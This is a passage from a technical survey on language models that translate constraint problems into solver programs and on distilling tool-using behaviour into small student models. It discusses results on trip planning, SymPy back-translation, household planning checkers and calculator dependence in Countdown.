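Reasoning models have weakened the case for solvers. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on house puzzles and on scheduling meetings, trips and visits to friends. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, did better in 12 of 16 comparisons when they solved the problems in writing. For two ordinary models the result was even, at 4 of 8. The weakest of the six, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, did better with programs, as CodeLlama had.

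Models that translated problems into programs were still less accurate on larger problems. In 10 of 12 comparisons using Python programs, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest. In a sample of Qwen3's programs, wrongly written constraints caused 95% of the semantic errors. Typical mistakes were a miscopied time or a start time treated as an end time. Letting the models revise their programs removed most syntax errors but could not correct a wrong plan that the solver had accepted.

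Reasoning in writing had its clearest advantage on trip planning, and unstated rules may partly explain this. One problem is to plan a seven-day trip with four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn. The stays add up to nine days because a day with a flight counts for both cities, a rule the problem leaves out. A model that reasons in writing can notice the mismatch and reinterpret the question, but a program that assigns each day to a single city will find no valid plan.

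Many reasoning models also solve the problem while they are supposed to be translating it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 translations by three models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters. In 85% of them, the model tried out possible answers before it wrote the program, and these attempts took up 24% of its reasoning. Most programs still searched from scratch, but 9% reused some or all of the model's answer, and 47 programs just printed it. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the programs that searched for a solution.

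Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the program the actual values only when it ran, removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy. A model can therefore translate a problem well without being able to solve it, as a small model with a solver has to do.

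## Training a small model to imitate a tool-using system

Several of the small models in the last section learned to write solver input by copying a larger model's translations. The same method can teach a small model to search a text collection or run code. Some researchers also try to train a small model on a tool-using system so that it can then work without the tool.

### Two things called distillation

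Kang and colleagues illustrate the difference between reasoning distillation and agent distillation with a question about what $100 of Apple shares bought in 2010 would be worth in 2020. In reasoning distillation, the large model might answer in writing, by recalling the share prices and doing the arithmetic. A student trained on this text practises recalling prices and calculating, and later answers without tools. In agent distillation, the large model might instead search for the prices and run a short program. A student trained on the record of those actions learns to search and write code. The result is a hybrid, which still needs the search tool and the interpreter when it answers.

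Both methods train the student to give a high probability to the teacher's text. For a question x and a worked solution with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, reasoning distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + log p(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) + …],

where p is the student's probability for a token given everything before it. In agent distillation, the teacher's record is a series of steps. Each step has a thought r, an action a (a piece of Python code) and an observation o, which is whatever the tool returned. The quantity to reduce becomes

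−[log p(r_1, a_1 | x) + log p(r_2, a_2 | x, r_1, a_1, o_1) + …].

The observations appear only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the student reads them but is never trained to predict them. It learns to request a share price and use the reply, but not to produce the price itself. Zhao and colleagues kept facts out of the weights in the same way. A student trained only on reasoning has no tool to supply facts, and it learns few rare facts from its teacher.

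### One teacher and four students

The four Qwen2.5 students had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their 32-billion-parameter teacher worked through 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 2,000 competition problems from the MATH collection, both in prose and as an agent with Python and a Wikipedia search tool. After the researchers discarded wrong answers, about 2,000 examples remained for training.

The table shows the students' average accuracy over eight sets of questions, four factual and four mathematical. The students in the middle column wrote their reasoning after software had fetched passages for the question.

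| Student's parameters | Reasoning only (%) | Reasoning with retrieved text (%) | Tool-using (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 |
| 3 billion | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 |

The tool-using students were 6 to 7 points ahead of the reasoning-only students at every size. Those with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did as well as reasoning-only students at least twice as large. The full version of the method, with its extra sampling, raised the averages to between 21.9% and 42.6%.

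The averages combine very different results, as the scores of the 7-billion-parameter students show:

| Test set | Questions | Reasoning only (%) | Tool-using (%) | Teacher with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 500 | 31.0 | 51.2 | 56.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 500 | 26.8 | 45.2 | 49.8 |
| MuSiQue | 500 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 44.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 500 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
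| MATH500 | 500 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| AIME | 90 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| OlymMath | 200 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |

The gap is widest on questions that combine facts from several articles. On HotpotQA, even the 0.5-billion-parameter tool-using student (34.6%) beat the 7-billion-parameter reasoning-only student (31.0%) and came close to the teacher without tools (36.8%). Fetched passages alone raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning-only student's score to 42.8%, which accounts for more than half of the gain from tool use at that size. The rest probably came from searching again after reading the first results. On mathematics, the fetched passages distracted the same student, lowering its score on GSM-Hard, a test of school arithmetic with large numbers, from 67.6% to 60.6%.

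On MATH500, by contrast, the two smallest students did about equally well with and without tools, and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter students did 8 to 10 points worse with them. The teacher also did worse with tools, scoring 69.2% compared with 79.2% in prose, and the students copied this weakness. Kang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen2.5 models had already been trained heavily on written solutions to this kind of problem.

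The 3-billion-parameter student sometimes answered incorrectly after its program had computed a correct value. One problem was to find the angle between −π/2 and π/2 whose sine is −1/2. The program printed −0.5236, which is −π/6, but the student gave the exact value as 5π/6. Another problem was to find the range of (arccos x)² + (arcsin x)². The program correctly found the minimum, π²/8, but the student gave a range with no upper limit, although the function never exceeds 5π²/4.

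AIME has only 90 problems, too few to settle the comparison. The 7-billion-parameter students' scores of 10.0% and 11.1% are 9 and 10 correct answers. With 1.5 billion parameters, the reasoning-only student led 5 correct answers to 1.

The teacher averaged 46.0% with tools, and no student matched it. The best tool-using student in the first table scored lower than the teacher on all eight test sets, and the full version with extra sampling reached only 42.6%. The 7-billion-parameter tool-using student did about as well on average as the teacher without tools (39.5%), because its higher scores on facts offset its lower score on MATH500.

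### What the students learned

Reasoning distillation had very little effect in this study. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 33.2% to 33.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 29.2% to 27.7%. Two thousand worked solutions add little to models that have already seen many, so longer reasoning distillation would compete better with agent distillation, at least in mathematics. Agent distillation greatly improved the smallest models, which could not operate the tools before training. The 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 1.8% to 19.2% as an agent. The 7-billion-parameter model, which could already use the tools when prompted, gained only about 3 points.

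Coding ability does not seem to have limited the students. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter student with a version specialized in code lowered the average from 30.6% to 29.5%. Smaller students were worse at deciding when to search. They searched less often than larger ones and often relied on the first document even when it lacked the answer.

Students also picked up the teacher's style, with mixed results. Kang and colleagues found that the teacher, working as an agent, solved more hard MATH problems (67.1% instead of 58.4%) when its record opened with the first step of a written solution. Students trained on these records did better on hard mathematics but searched less. Asked about the founder of geometry, one answered "Euclid" from memory, while a student without this training ran a search.

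Extra sampling does not explain the factual gap. At 3 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues gave the reasoning-only student as many samples as the tool-using student and chose its answer by vote. Voting improved its score on MATH, where it was already ahead, but barely helped on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

The gap in mathematics depends on the starting model. *CLEANER* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with tools, compared training with and without a Python interpreter under identical settings. It reports that the interpreter raised average accuracy on mathematics and coding by 20% for Qwen2.5-7B but by only a little over 5% for the newer and smaller Qwen3-4B. Results from the Qwen2.5 students of Kang and colleagues may therefore overstate how much an interpreter helps a current small model.

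Imitation can also be less effective than reinforcement learning for teaching tool use. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own successful tool-using records, which raised its average score on three sets of search questions from 15.4% to 18.2%. Reinforcement learning that credited each tool call separately raised the same model's average to about 35%.

### Earlier results on medical questions

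Two years before the agent study, Kang and colleagues tested a simpler hybrid in the same paper as their theorem about memorization with a knowledge base. ChatGPT wrote explanations for training questions, and student models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters learned to write those explanations from the question and a few Wikipedia passages. During training, the passages came from a search using ChatGPT's explanation. A new question has no explanation to search with, so a second small network learned to choose, from 100 passages found using the question alone, the ones that a search with the explanation would have returned.

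| Accuracy (%) | 250 million | 780 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, training on answers only | 30.7 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| MedQA, reasoning distillation | 31.0 | 39.6 | 46.3 |
| MedQA, reasoning distillation with retrieval | 38.2 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| StrategyQA, training on answers only | 52.3 | 56.3 | 51.5 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning distillation | 55.4 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning distillation with retrieval | 56.6 | 66.0 | 70.6 |

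Kang and colleagues emphasize that the 250-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on answers, on both MedQA and StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. This comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval. The larger model had learned almost nothing on StrategyQA, where random guessing would score 50%. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on ChatGPT's explanations, without retrieval, beat the smaller model by 8 points on MedQA and 12 on StrategyQA. On a third set, elementary science questions, the smaller model scored 59.3%, while the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on answers scored 74.6%.

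On MedQA, the explanations helped the largest model more than the smallest, adding 8.9 points against 0.3. Retrieval then helped the smallest more, adding 7.1 points against 2.6 for the largest. Which passages were retrieved mattered most for the smallest model, which scored 33.1% with ordinary keyword search and 38.2% when the second network chose them. Extra training on biomedical abstracts, meant to store the knowledge in the weights instead, improved the smallest model only marginally.

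These models are now old, but their errors resemble those of recent hybrids. Kang and colleagues examined 30 questions that ChatGPT answered correctly but the 3-billion-parameter hybrid did not. In 15 of them, the search missed the relevant passage, and in the other 15 the model had the passage but answered wrongly.

### Rewriting tool calls as prose

A student model can also learn from a tool-using teacher without using tools itself, if the tool's work is first put into words. In *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 25,000 mathematics problems to solve by calling functions from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and it solved about 11,600. The same model then rewrote each tool call as a short worked solution, and they kept the rewrite only if it reached the same result as the tool.

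For example, one SymPy call solves x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16 together and returns (1, √15) and (1, −√15). The prose version subtracts one equation from the other to get x = 1, then substitutes to get y² = 15. A final rewrite joined these pieces into one solution that doesn't mention a tool.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the results and tested it without tools:

| Test set | Change (points) | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
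|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.4 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 | −4.2 | 82.4 | 78.2 |
| AMC | +1.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Olympiad Bench | +1.9 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| AIME | +2.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

They interpret the gains on competition problems as evidence that the model had absorbed knowledge from the tool. The losses are better established than the gains, because if the AIME test had 90 problems, the model went from 7 correct answers to 9, whereas the drop on MATH500 is 21 questions out of 500. They did not train a second student on ordinary written solutions, so the gains may have nothing to do with SymPy.

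The trained model overcomplicated simple problems. One school question gives the weights of five animals relative to one another and asks for their total weight, including their container. The original model added the weights and got 260 pounds. The trained model set up variables and equations, miscopied "blue beetle" as a nonsense word, and got 270. It had learned the tool's systematic method but not its accuracy, and each extra equation gave it another chance to make a mistake.

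The prose versions nearly always matched the tool's result for factoring expressions and evaluating definite integrals, but less often for inequalities and systems of linear equations. When the teacher can't reproduce the tool's result in writing, the student has no correct prose to copy.

### A planner that works without its checker

*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with household tasks for robots. The model receives a scene description and a request, such as putting a candle in a gift basket, and writes a sequence of actions. A small symbolic program then steps through the actions and checks that each is possible at that point. It records an error if, for example, the plan puts the candle into a closed basket. A plan passes only if it reaches every goal without an error.

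The teacher, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, wrote several plans per task, and Qwen3-8B trained on the shortest one that passed the checker. Qwen3-8B then trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the checker. A plan that reached a share G of its goals earned −0.5 + 2.5 × G points, lost 1 point for any impossible action, and gained 0.5 for reaching every goal. A perfect plan therefore earned 2.5 points, a plan that reached every goal but included an impossible action earned 1.5, and an error-free plan that reached half its goals earned 0.75.

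Imitation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 77.3% to 92.3% on 97 tasks that Shi and colleagues had held back from training, one passing plan short of the teacher's 92.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 96.2%, and an added reward for short answers brought it to 97.3%. The strongest large model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 93.8%. The student could overtake its teacher because the reward came from the checker, not from the teacher's plans. The student does not use the checker when it answers.

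The student has not learned to imitate a planner, however, because the checker only tests plans that a model has written and never searches for one. The original 8-billion-parameter model already passed on 77% of the tasks, so the tasks probably need little search. In the planning tests of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model solved only 15.5% of the tasks when it wrote its plans directly.

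Whether a small model can learn to work without the tool seems to depend on how much work the tool does for each answer. Household plans consist of a few steps whose conditions a model can learn, and the checker selected good examples and rewarded good attempts. In the SymPy study, the tool carried out the algebra, which the student then had to do by itself. On the long formulas of Koplow and colleagues, even a model given a correct program in its input could not carry out the steps. A student that has learned which steps to take may therefore still be unreliable at carrying out thousands of them.

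Training with a checker can also pass errors in the formal task description on to the student model. Shi and colleagues generated such descriptions automatically from 50 videos, and the symbolic program accepted all 50. A language model that judged them against the written task accepted 74%, and 36 of the 50 matched the official version on the essentials. Most of the mismatches involved decorative objects, but the symbolic program would also have accepted a wrong goal, and the student would then have learned to plan for it.

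### Learning the manual by heart

Other researchers move only the tool descriptions into the weights. The model still calls the tools, so it remains a hybrid, but its input no longer has to include their descriptions. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, tried this with 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. The tool descriptions take up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in a typical request. They trained adapters for Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B on about 1,700 examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with access to the descriptions.

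Each plan received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its choice of tools matched a reference plan. The untrained Gemma model scored 0 without the tool descriptions and 0.47 with them. After training, the Gemma model scored about 0.64 and the Qwen model about 0.61, both without the descriptions. The test had only 30 scenarios. It also included no trained model that could read the descriptions, so the gain may come from practice at planning rather than from memorizing the descriptions. One result suggests this: training on example plans alone worked as well as training on plans and questions about the tools, while training on the questions alone did poorly.

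The training damaged other abilities, lowering accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions from 84% to 67% for Gemma and from 75% to 46% for Qwen. The training process itself probably caused the damage, as with the models that memorized synthetic facts. Lack of capacity can't be the cause, because the descriptions contain at most about 38,000 bits, which would fit in about 19,000 parameters at 2 bits each, and Qwen's adapter alone has about 65 million parameters.

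Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, scaled this up to thousands of tools. They gave each tool its own token and trained the model to name the token from the tool's documentation and to recite the documentation from the token. They also trained it to use the tools while reasoning. On tools included in its training, the model produced exactly the right call 74.1% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the best system that looked up the documentation for each request. On a different collection of tools, both did badly, at 26.0% and 17.5%. Learned documentation also goes out of date, and adding a tool requires more training, whereas a system that looks up the documentation needs only a new entry.

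### When the tool is taken away

A model that trains with a tool may come to depend on it. In a 2026 student project, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to play Countdown, in which a player combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model first imitated about 4,900 solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model used a calculator. Three versions of this model then trained with reinforcement learning, one without a calculator, one with a calculator throughout, and one with a calculator that became gradually less available and disappeared for the last third of training. A fourth model skipped imitation and trained without a calculator.

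| Correct attempts (%) | Tested without calculator | Tested with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then no calculator | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| Imitation, then calculator throughout | 3.6 | 54.3 |
| Imitation, then calculator withdrawn gradually | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| No imitation, no calculator | 55.3 | 58.8 |

The model that always had a calculator during training almost completely failed without one. In about two-thirds of its attempts it still tried to call the missing calculator, so it had not necessarily lost the ability to do arithmetic. Asked to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73, it first wrote a call for 73 − 49 − 41, which is −17. It ran out of tokens after 135 calls without giving an answer. Gradually withdrawing the calculator during training prevented the failure, and the model's reward kept rising after the calculator was gone.

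The fourth model did about as well without a calculator as the calculator-trained model did with one, so the tool gave no advantage on this task. The sums are small, and the hard part is finding the right combination. The imitation stage itself lowered the score by about 18 points, probably because it overwrote skills the model already had. Each result comes from one training run and 50 test puzzles, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, but the fall to 3.6% is far larger than that.

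The habit of calling the calculator seems to have started with the imitation. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model instead imitated a small set of solutions it had written itself, it rarely called the calculator afterwards, and training with the calculator available did no harm. Rewards can then strengthen the habit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) traces unnecessary tool calls partly to rewards that depend only on the final answer, since a correct answer receives the same reward with or without a needless call. Balancing the reward removed 66.7% of the unnecessary calls from a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering its accuracy.

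Training a small model to use tools does not have to make it dependent on them. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use search and Python. When tested without tools afterwards, the models scored within 0.3 points of their original results on general knowledge and school arithmetic. The method adds an output to the network that estimates, at each point, the probability that the final answer will be right. The reward for a tool call is the change in that estimate. A search that raises it from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a reward of 0.4, while a search that leaves it at 0.9 gets no reward.

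They also forced the models to call a tool on 200 questions that the models could answer alone, and returned garbled text as the tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 77.5% to 69.5%. Both still answered most of the questions correctly, whereas the Countdown model stalled when it received no reply.

The two experiments differ in more than the reward. Kumar and colleagues' models were at least six times larger and did not begin by copying another model's tool calls. They could already solve more than 90% of the school arithmetic problems without a tool, so there was little to gain from training them to use one.
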